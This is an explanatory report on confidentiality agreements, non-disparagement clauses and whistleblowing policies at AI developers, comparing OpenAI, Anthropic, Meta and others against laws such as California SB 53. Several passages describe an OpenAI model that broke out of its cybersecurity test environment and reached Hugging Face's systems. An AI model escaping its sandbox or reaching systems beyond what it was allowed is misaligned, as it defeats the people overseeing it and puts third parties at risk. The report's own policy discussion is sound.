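# Employee disclosure rules and protected channels for safety concerns at AI developers

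## What AI company staff know and what limits their speech

Employee disclosure rules are the contracts, company policies and laws that determine what staff may reveal about their company's work, to whom, and whether the employer may punish them for it. Staff at the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, often have safety-relevant information, which is information that bears on whether an AI system, or the way the company builds, tests or guards it, could cause serious harm. Most of these staff have also agreed in writing to keep what they learn at work confidential.

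A developer trains and tests a model, and often has its own staff use it, before releasing it to customers. Outsiders learn about that period mainly from what the company chooses to publish. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and aims to have independent outsiders review the reports. Anthropic itself decides which sensitive details, such as its training methods, to redact.

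Transformer's late 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says that the public or a regulator would likely learn only from insiders whether a company applies its voluntary safety standards. This is a little overstated, because some developers also let outside evaluators assess their models or safety practices. But these evaluators usually work under an agreement with the developer and depend on it for access.

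A case from the summer of 2026 gives an idea of what staff might see first. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, ask what would have happened if an employee had spotted the danger beforehand and told a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether US law would have protected that person. (Koch founded a group that campaigns for such protection, so he is not a neutral party, but it is hard to think of anyone outside OpenAI who could have given the warning.)

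Staff can also be wrong. An engineer sees one part of a large project, may not know that another team has already fixed the problem, and may have a grudge. Transformer reports that executives fear staff would release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Even a sincere warning can be an information hazard, meaning information that could help someone cause harm if it spread, such as a description of how to get past a model's safeguards. So almost everyone in this debate wants some limits on disclosure.

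### Contracts, secrets and equity

A confidentiality agreement, often called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, is a contract in which a worker promises not to reveal the employer's non-public information. Staff typically sign one when they join, and it still binds them after they leave. These agreements tend to cover anything not generally known outside the company, including failed safety tests as well as source code. They do not cover opinions based on public facts, so a worker who has signed one may still call a company reckless for releasing a model, as long as the remark uses no inside information. US courts also generally will not enforce an NDA against a worker who reports a suspected crime to the authorities.

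A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism is true and reveals nothing secret. Employers have routinely put these clauses into separation agreements for years, according to the employment lawyer Shen (2024) in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story*. They have a reason unrelated to hiding dangers. Departures get messy, and a company often cannot answer a former employee's public complaints without risking a lawsuit, so it offers severance pay in exchange for silence. But a clause written to stop complaints about a manager also stops warnings about an AI model. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces much of the labour law for private employers, decided against such clauses in severance agreements, though the effect depended on whether the federal courts upheld the decision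 (Fortune, 2023).

Trade-secret law applies even to staff who have signed no agreement. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, plainly qualify. The fact that a company skipped a test fits the definition less easily, since a competitor would gain little from knowing it, but revealing it could still breach a confidentiality agreement. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or if they include it in a court filing under seal. This exception does not cover disclosures to a newspaper or reports of a danger that breaks no law.

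Under at-will employment, the default in the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time for any reason that the law does not specifically exclude. This rule doesn't forbid speech, but workers who speak out may risk their jobs. Transformer reports that most OpenAI staff work on these terms and could lose large future payouts if the company dismissed them. The law can limit the employer's power by making a report a protected disclosure, which means that the law or a binding policy forbids punishing the person who made it. Punishment for such a report is called retaliation, and it includes dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or any other harm that an employer imposes on someone because they raised a concern.

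It is hard to prove that an employee was dismissed for raising safety concerns. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues have little means of telling which account is right, and those colleagues have to decide whether to raise concerns of their own.

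Equity, meaning shares or similar stakes, makes up much of the pay at AI companies. It vests, or becomes the worker's own, in stages over several years. Workers who leave or lose their jobs forfeit the unvested part, so they have more to lose by doing anything that might get them fired. Vested equity in a private company is less secure than wages already paid, because holders can usually sell it only when the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher, now running a start-up, who was still worrying in July 2026 about vested OpenAI equity that he could not sell and that made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Someone in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with his former employer even if nobody threatens him.

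### Who speaks, what they reveal and to whom

Any disclosure rule has to cover who is speaking, what they reveal, and who receives it. The speaker might be a junior engineer, a contractor, the head of a safety team, or someone who left last year. They might reveal an opinion, a description of a problem, or a document.

The recipient may be the company itself, reached through an internal channel such as a manager, a hotline or a board committee. An external channel leads to a body outside the company with authority to receive reports, such as a regulator or a legislature. The recipient may also be an outside evaluator, an option that OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 have brought into the debate. Telling the press or the public at large is a public disclosure.

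The limits on an employee's speech depend on both what she discloses and to whom. Suppose an engineer learns that her company released a model before finishing a test it had promised to run. If she says publicly only that she no longer trusts the company's judgement, she reveals no inside information, and only a non-disparagement agreement would restrict her. If she says publicly that the test was unfinished, she probably breaches her confidentiality agreement, though she could tell a board committee the same thing without breaching it. If she hands over the test report, she may also disclose a trade secret or create an information hazard. But sending the same report in confidence to a government official could fall within the 2016 exception if she suspected that the release broke a law. If a company's policy says only that she may "raise safety concerns", she has to guess at most of these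 distinctions.

### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

The present debate started on 17 May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Willison (2024), a software blogger who quoted the report that day, noted that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it, and that departing employees who declined to sign could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars.

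*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the central clauses. Departing employees had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", refrain from disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and accept liability for all damages that OpenAI might incur from a breach. The post also interprets a clause on "interference" as a ban on anything that might make OpenAI less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the clause was only meant to stop departing employees from taking business relationships with them. His reading seems better, since the clause lists relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and the like, but the ban on disparagement was broad even without the interference clause.

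Piper published the documents on 22 May in a follow-up report that North County Cruisers has reposted. A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units. In two cases that she reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, and when the employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, company representatives pushed back and reminded them that their equity was at risk. One man refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then said he would keep his equity but threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers. This allowed the company to say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, while making his close to worthless to him. The incorporation papers of the entity that handled the equity gave OpenAI full discretion over who could sell, and also let it reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed. A California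 employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the agreement. Sayidali and colleagues put the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million; he estimated that it was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still limited him to voicing opinions and discussing what was already public. He may not have planned it, but refusing also left him free to mention the agreement, which people who had signed could not do.

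OpenAI retreated within a week. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never clawed back vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo pointed out that the leaked papers, some reportedly signed by Altman and other executives, complicated such claims. On 23 May the company promised former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI also said that it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had made the same promise in return.

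The number of people this freed is uncertain. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported a release. But the estimate was based on a list of former staff, not signatures, and several people on the list replied that they had never signed. Piper commented under the post that, apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the release. People who had signed earlier did not always get the email but could get released by asking. She had spoken with many former employees, and any who were still bound could have told her anonymously, so her account deserves more weight than the low public count. The release's legal standing is less certain. One recipient noted that it came as an informal email, while the original agreement allowed changes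 only in writing signed by both parties.

The same person, by then at METR, an outside evaluator, doubted that the clause had mattered as much as people supposed, and said fear of financial penalties had never affected their own decisions. In their experience, the confidentiality agreement held researchers back most, since almost any criticism worth making relies on something the critic saw inside the company. Two lesser restraints were the companies' informal power to back away from a collaboration or make life harder for a critic's friends, and researchers' own wish to look like neutral experts. This is the testimony of one person who had already sold their equity, and the former employees Piper interviewed described real pressure. Still, the point about confidentiality seems right. OpenAI withdrew its ban on criticism but kept its ban on revealing what staff had seen, so the argument quickly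 moved to confidentiality agreements. They were challenged first in the "Right to Warn" open letter of June 2024, which Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* describes, and then in a complaint to the US securities regulator.

### Terms at other developers

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. In mid-2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had put them by default into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had started removing them that June, and would not enforce old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. He also said that some past agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could mention them. A former employee who had signed one in 2022 replied that theirs had clearly barred them from mentioning it. The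 secrecy was as bad as OpenAI's, but leavers had much less to lose by refusing to sign, because they gave up a severance payment but kept the pay they had already earned. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update to its policy on retaliation and on reporting breaches of its scaling rules. The update adds reporting channels and a way for staff to make informal inquiries.

Meta has not loosened its restrictions on employee speech and may have tightened them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's assessment of AI developers, says that Meta has a decent whistleblowing policy on paper but weakens it in practice, because it has held someone to a promise not to criticise the company and has stifled dissent in other ways. The best-known former employee Meta has silenced is Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a director of public policy at Facebook, who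 published a critical book about the company. Transformer reports that Meta enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting the book, and at a public event in London in late 2025 she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook. She did not build AI models, but Meta could use the same method against someone who did.

Little is publicly known about the exit terms that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft use in 2026. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, did not respond when Transformer asked whether it would publish a whistleblowing policy for its AI staff.

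People who agree that the 2024 exit agreements were indefensible still disagree about what should replace them. Some want staff to settle safety concerns inside the company, where the people who can fix a problem already have the facts and secrets don't get out. Others would protect reports to government, because a company is a poor judge of its own conduct and a regulator can keep a secret. A third group would protect the right to speak to the public, because managers and officials may both fail to act. Advocates of graded duties would apply stricter or different rules depending on a person's rank, role or access. For example, the head of a safety team might be required to report a problem that a junior engineer could choose whether to report.

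## The case for resolving safety concerns inside the company

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous usually wants the problem fixed, and the developer can do that faster than anyone else because it can stop a training run, postpone a launch or switch a model off. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had realised, shortly before the cybersecurity evaluation in the summer of 2026, that the model could break out of its test environment. Her managers could have called off the evaluation the same day, whereas a regulator would first have had to find someone who understood the problem and then work out whether it had any power to intervene.

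Colleagues also have the context to judge a concern. The engineer who learns that her company released a model before finishing a promised test may not know that another team had run an equivalent test, or that the company had removed the feature the test covered. A colleague can tell her so in five minutes, while a journalist or an official would have to ask the company and wait for its lawyers. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) similarly describes judging a safety concern as often "a high context endeavor" and asks staff to start with ordinary research, product and launch discussions.

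Some safety concerns involve information that is itself dangerous, such as a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. An engineer can share everything she has inside the company, but to report the problem outside she must either send dangerous material to people who may not be able to protect it or describe the problem too vaguely for anyone to check. In a January 2026 statement, OpenAI (2026) defended its continuing ban on revealing trade secrets by citing the technology's implications for US national security. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on the ground that these could expose trade secrets. That takes the argument too far, because the danger is a strong reason not to publish a method for defeating safeguards but a much weaker reason not to tell an official who has to keep it secret. Many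 concerns, such as a skipped test, also involve no dangerous detail.

Most people who report concerns raise them internally first. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the advocacy group AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on this point. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised the matter with their employer. So even someone who wants strong external channels has a reason to care whether the internal ones work.

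These arguments depend on someone inside the company understanding the concern, having the power to act on it, and being willing to act when that is expensive. Company policies show how far developers have tried to meet these conditions.

### Following a report through OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published its first policy, which was three pages long, in October 2024, a few months after the row over its exit agreements. The version of 12 January 2026 is 13 pages long, and OpenAI does not appear to have replaced it.

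The two versions differ most in what staff may report. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) treated an AI safety problem as misconduct if it broke a law or a company policy. Objections to launches, research plans or strategy counted as "concerns about business or policy decisions" and went to the teams responsible for the subject, which would often be the teams that had made the decision. The 2026 version adds a separate category, the "AI Safety Concern", for any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include weak safeguards against known misuse, gaps in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults before others do), and failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks. The engineer with the unfinished test could use this category without showing that anyone had broken a law.

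An employee might still not know whether she is reporting misconduct or a safety concern, and the difference matters because OpenAI investigates misconduct but only reviews safety concerns. Under the new version, an *intentional* violation of the company's AI safety policies is misconduct, while noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is listed as a safety concern. Someone who sees that a test never finished will rarely know whether a manager skipped it on purpose.

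An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to their manager, Human Resources, Legal, Compliance, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting service that the company opened in April 2024. OpenAI prefers that employees raise safety concerns in normal discussion, but they may take them to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Managers have an additional duty to pass concerns on. Employees who use the Integrity Line can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify them.

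Technical anonymity offers limited protection because a report's contents can help identify who sent it. If only four people knew that the test was unfinished, one of them must have sent the report. The 2024 version of OpenAI's policy forbade staff to try to find out who had sent an anonymous report. The general terms of the 2026 version no longer contain that ban, although a European appendix forbids OpenAI to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without explicit consent. The omission is odd, since the 2026 version is longer and the ban placed no burden on the company.

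### Who investigates, and who gets an answer

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews those involved, decides whether somebody broke a law or policy, and agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. For some types of cases, including retaliation, it may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has punished them. Serious allegations may go to the board's Audit Committee.

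A safety concern follows a shorter path. Compliance and subject-matter experts review whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. If the reviewers conclude that it was a business decision made with appropriate involvement, the matter ends there. Otherwise, they may refer it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells an anonymous reporter when the review has finished, but the policy sets no deadline for this. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rightly lists the new deadlines among the policy's main improvements. However, they appear in the part on misconduct, so an engineer whose concern is purely about safety does not clearly benefit from any of them.

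Compliance also decides whether her concern goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee. As AIWI points out, the policy gives a reporter who disagrees with the outcome no appeal and no direct route to the committee. This gap could matter more than any of the others if the concern is about a launch that the chief executive wants.

The best-known objection to internal channels is that reports may go to the company's own lawyers. Transformer observed that OpenAI's 2024 policy routed reports through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf in any dispute that followed. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group quoted by AIWI, warns insiders that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and don't have to pass complaints to the government. The company might also claim attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, over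 its discussions of a report. A worker who later sued for retaliation would then struggle to find out what her managers had known.

OpenAI responded by putting Compliance at the centre of the process. AIWI calls this a partial fix because the policy does not explain how independent Compliance is of the legal department, Human Resources or the executives. In the company's defence, an investigation into a possible breach of law needs people who know the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also all claimed, in survey answers reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that their whistleblowing staff can open investigations into senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. If true, this answers much of the objection, but nobody outside the companies has been able to check it.

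### What the promise against retaliation is worth

OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which it defines as reasonably believing that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. People who raise concerns keep this protection even if they turn out to be wrong. The definition of retaliation is fairly broad and includes isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is a problem because a manager who wants to punish a critic will normally describe the punishment as performance management.

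A worker may also be unable to enforce the promise. AIWI notes that an internal policy creates legal rights only if it says so and the employment contract does not disclaim them, and American technology companies generally use at-will disclaimers. Statutes protect some reports, but the protection can depend on where the report went. For instance, the Supreme Court has held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial-reform law, do not protect someone who reported only inside the company. A public promise has some force even without a court behind it, since a company caught breaking it loses the trust of the researchers it wants to hire, but this works only when outsiders can tell that the promise was broken.

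In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that the company acted on pretexts and punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation had found violations of clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

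OpenAI may be right. Companies have good reasons to keep personnel files private, and a safety researcher can mishandle secrets like anybody else. But OpenAI investigated the case, decided it and wrote the only public summary of the findings, so the three researchers' former colleagues have to take either OpenAI's word or theirs. The researchers warned that their dismissal was already making people at OpenAI more cautious. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the episode as evidence against self-policing in general. One disputed case is too little evidence for that, but it does show that a company can follow its internal process exactly as written and still fail to persuade the people who are supposed to rely on it.

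AIWI also reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Most people report internally first, and an employer cannot easily punish someone whose report it has never heard of, so the figure is weak evidence of how often internal reporters face retaliation. Still, it is a reason not to assume that reporting internally is the safe option.

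OpenAI's position is that staff should preferably raise concerns internally, may always take them to government, and should mostly keep them from the public. In its 2024 policy, the company said it did not prohibit reports to agencies. In the 2026 version, it tells staff that they are "always free" to go to an outside authority, such as Congress or the California Attorney General's hotline, without warning the company first. The policy lists media leaks as misconduct, and only its European appendix describes circumstances in which the law may protect a worker who speaks to the press.

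### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dates from December 2025 and was updated in March 2026. Other company policies, unpublished when AIWI assessed this one, cover other violations of law and other misconduct. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service, to the Responsible Scaling Officer. At the time of publication, this was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about the officer go to the company's President.

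The executive in charge of the scaling policy also receives complaints that someone has broken it. That executive understands the rules and can act on a complaint, but is also under pressure to defend their own decisions. Critics saw a similar conflict in OpenAI's legal department, where the pressure came from having to defend the company in court.

The scope of the reporting policy depends on the scaling policy, which Anthropic can rewrite. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. If a revision drops a commitment, ignoring it is no longer a breach, so an employee who thinks the commitment was necessary has nothing to report under the reporting policy and would need another channel. Besides the anonymous line, *Voluntary Commitments*, a page on Anthropic's website, lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

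Anthropic went further than OpenAI on a few points. AIWI reads Anthropic's policy as open to some research partners and evaluation organisations as well as staff. Anthropic also committed to measuring compliance through continuous monitoring and internal and external reviews. During an earlier review with METR, it had given some informal information about use of the channel. The policy describes internal reports of scaling-policy breaches as legally protected from retaliation, although AIWI could not tell which law this relied on.

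The other large developers have published only partial information about how staff can raise concerns. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy for AI staff at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google's general code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, for contractors as well as employees. Meta's code refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the public could not access. xAI has said its staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Microsoft, like most big public companies, has a general code of conduct and an integrity hotline, but neither is designed for staff who think a model is unsafe.

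### How outsiders rate the policies

In July 2025, AIWI started its Publish Your Policies campaign, which calls on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company staff, legal experts and academics. The campaign's open call, AIWI's *AI Companies*, argues that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets, that staff are more likely to trust a channel they can examine before they need it, and that outside criticism improves the rules. It lists companies that already publish their policies, including ASML, Heineken and Tata Steel. Koch told Transformer that one AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but he declined to name it.

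The campaign rates transparency in levels and does not assess the quality of the rules. At Level 0, a company discloses only that a policy exists. Level 1 requires it to publish the policy itself, including its scope, channels, timelines, appeals and guarantees of independence. Level 2 requires it to publish evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, how many reporters complained of retaliation and how many later left.

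AIWI puts OpenAI at Level 1. That is generous by AIWI's own criteria, which include a clear statement that the policy creates enforceable rights and an explanation of the appeal process. Its review found neither in OpenAI's policy. AIWI's December 2025 post credits Anthropic with policy transparency too, but the campaign's table still lists Anthropic at Level 0. None of the six developers in the table reaches Level 2.

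The lack of outcome figures is the hardest gap to excuse, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether a channel gets problems fixed or only records them. A company that receives few reports may be unable to publish exact numbers without exposing the people who made them, but it could still publish rounded figures or a yearly summary. AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases, usually in the annual report. AIWI also interviewed an unstated number of current and former AI staff and concluded that a large share did not know or understand their own company's system. One anonymous respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using it.

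The November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* scores each company from 0 to 10 on criteria in five groups.

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation process | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
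| Monitoring and quality control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The three leading companies score well on reporting channels, anonymity and the range of concerns that staff may report, but badly on how they handle reports after receiving them. They differ on how many kinds of people their policies protect: Anthropic and Google scored 10, and OpenAI scored 3. None of the five companies scored any points for having an appeal process, acknowledging reports within seven days or measuring results. OpenAI's revision two months later improved on some of these points, at least for misconduct.

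The higher scores need some caution because they are based partly on what companies told the institute about themselves. Google scored highest without a public policy. OpenAI's score for protecting disclosures to the media rose from 0 in the July 2025 edition to 10 in November, although neither the Future of Life Institute's criterion nor OpenAI's published policy had changed. In the survey, OpenAI ticked the broadest option for protecting external disclosure but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. The tick probably explains the 10, and a worker who relied on the score when calling a newspaper would be making a serious mistake.

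The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on governance and accountability, of which whistleblowing is only one part. It gives Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

### Disagreement without misconduct

Many of the most important safety concerns involve no accusation of wrongdoing. A researcher may think that a test was too easy, or that a risk her managers accepted is too high. An investigator can read files and interview people to establish whether someone falsified a test result, but that won't establish whether a 2 per cent failure rate is acceptable. For that question, the researcher needs a competent reviewer who did not make the original decision, an answer with reasons, and somewhere to take the concern if the answer is bad. OpenAI's safety track recognises the difference, but it mainly checks whether the right people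 decided with enough information, and those people may still have decided wrongly.

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could contest a policy without resigning or leaking. They send a message, alone or with co-signers, to the Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the Secretary of State. Under the department's rules, that office passes the message to the Secretary and other senior officials, acknowledges it within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Diplomats cannot appeal the reply. The rules forbid reprisals, and allegations of fraud or other misconduct go to the inspector general instead.

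The State Department's Dissent Channel has a mixed record. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, sent Washington his staff's dissent from the US government's silence about killings by the Pakistani army. The policy stayed the same, and the Nixon administration removed him from his post. In July 2021 about two dozen diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse, which it did a month later. The warning reached the Secretary of State, who said he had read it and replied. The department does not regularly publish what becomes of these messages. Outsiders mostly know about those that leaked or that historians obtained decades later, so it is hard to say how often the channel changes anything.

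The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American civilian reactors, gives its own staff a stronger procedure. An employee who disagrees with an established position on a technical or regulatory matter can file a differing professional opinion, normally after trying informal discussion. The head of the office appoints a three-person panel, choosing one member from names the employee proposes. The panel examines the issue and reports to the office head, who gives a written decision. The employee may then appeal to the agency's Executive Director for Operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The agency can publish the file if the employee wants it to.

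Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should stop operating until its owner had shown it to be safe. The agency rejected his opinion in 2014 and then rejected his appeal, more than a year after he had filed. A good process will reject some objections, so his loss doesn't prove that this one failed. The agency gave him its reasons in writing, and outsiders can read the dispute and judge it for themselves. But even with this procedure in place, staff surveys at the agency have found doubts about the process and fear that using it would damage a career.

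An AI developer could copy much of this process without disclosing confidential information, because the panel, the written reasons and the appeal would all be internal. The arguments for settling concerns inside the company therefore support all three. The timetable would have to be shorter, because a decision after ten months is useless when the launch is next week. Finding three neutral people for the panel would also be harder. Most of the people at a developer who are qualified to judge a model may have worked on it, and nearly all of them own equity whose value could depend on the launch, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't earn money when a reactor runs.

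### A contact point on the board

A company can let staff take safety concerns to people who do not report to management. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest that an ethics board could serve as a trusted contact point. In their example, an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, but the research lead threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. The ethics board could bring the case to the risk committee of the company's board of directors, which can take it up with management. The ethics board could also advise the engineer on legal help, or on going to a government agency or the press.

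Such a board could be more independent than Compliance, and because it would be inside the company or under contract to it, sensitive details would stay confidential. Schuett and colleagues say that for this to work, staff must trust the board and know that it offers this help, and at least one member needs experience with whistleblowers. They call the idea very promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse". A board that promised protection and could not provide it would expose people who might otherwise have kept quiet or gone to a lawyer.

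Most developers would have little to build on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve companies and found independent oversight largely absent. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so some companies may do more than their frameworks describe.

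An ethics board also needs some power over the company. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon, a maker of police equipment, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members then resigned.

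## The case for protected reporting to government

Supporters of protected reporting to government argue that a company should not be the only judge of complaints against itself, however carefully it designs the process. Ethics boards and compliance offices are still part of the company whose conduct is in question. A developer that postpones a launch loses money and perhaps its lead over a competitor, while most of the people a bad decision would harm are outsiders with no say in it.

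According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI staff had warned executives about loose supervision of the company's model tests, and that the executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. If that is accurate, the warnings reached the right people, who understood and rejected them. A better hotline would not have helped, because staff who disagreed with the decision needed someone else to take their concerns to.

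Reporting to government also need not make a company's secrets public. Drug companies routinely give the US Food and Drug Administration details of how they make their products, and a federal official who reveals a trade secret without legal authority commits a crime. A regulator can often demand documents, so the engineer may only need to tell an official what to ask for. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents and on the companies' safeguards (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

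This argument is weaker for legislatures. The US Constitution shields members of Congress from prosecution for what they say as part of their legislative work. That protection allowed Senator Mike Gravel to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting in 1971. An employee with a working method for defeating a model's safeguards should probably send it to an agency, even where the law would protect sending it to a senator.

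### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. Few laws say how a developer must build or test a model, so a company can take a serious risk without breaking any. The staff who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter complained that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated", as quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) found that AI staff still had no protections specific to them and relied on patchy state laws.

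Suppose again that an OpenAI engineer had foreseen, before the cybersecurity evaluation of summer 2026, that the model could escape and reach another company's systems. She would have found a danger, but she would struggle to name a law her employer was about to break, because computer-crime statutes mostly punish intentional intrusion and the model could break in without anyone at OpenAI intending it. If the law protected only reports of illegality, she would have to guess how a court might later classify something that had not happened yet.

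Legislators can close this gap by imposing safety duties on developers, so that more dangers involve a breach that staff can report. They can also protect reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. California and the European Union have relied mostly on new duties. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect some reports of danger directly, but it has not become law.

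| | California SB 53 | California Labor Code 1102.5 | EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | S. 1792 (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors, shareholders, and people who help them | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
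| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of a statute, rule or regulation | A breach of EU law in listed fields, and of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system |
| To whom | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues who can investigate | Government agencies, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | The employer, national authorities, or EU bodies such as the AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, or colleagues who can act |
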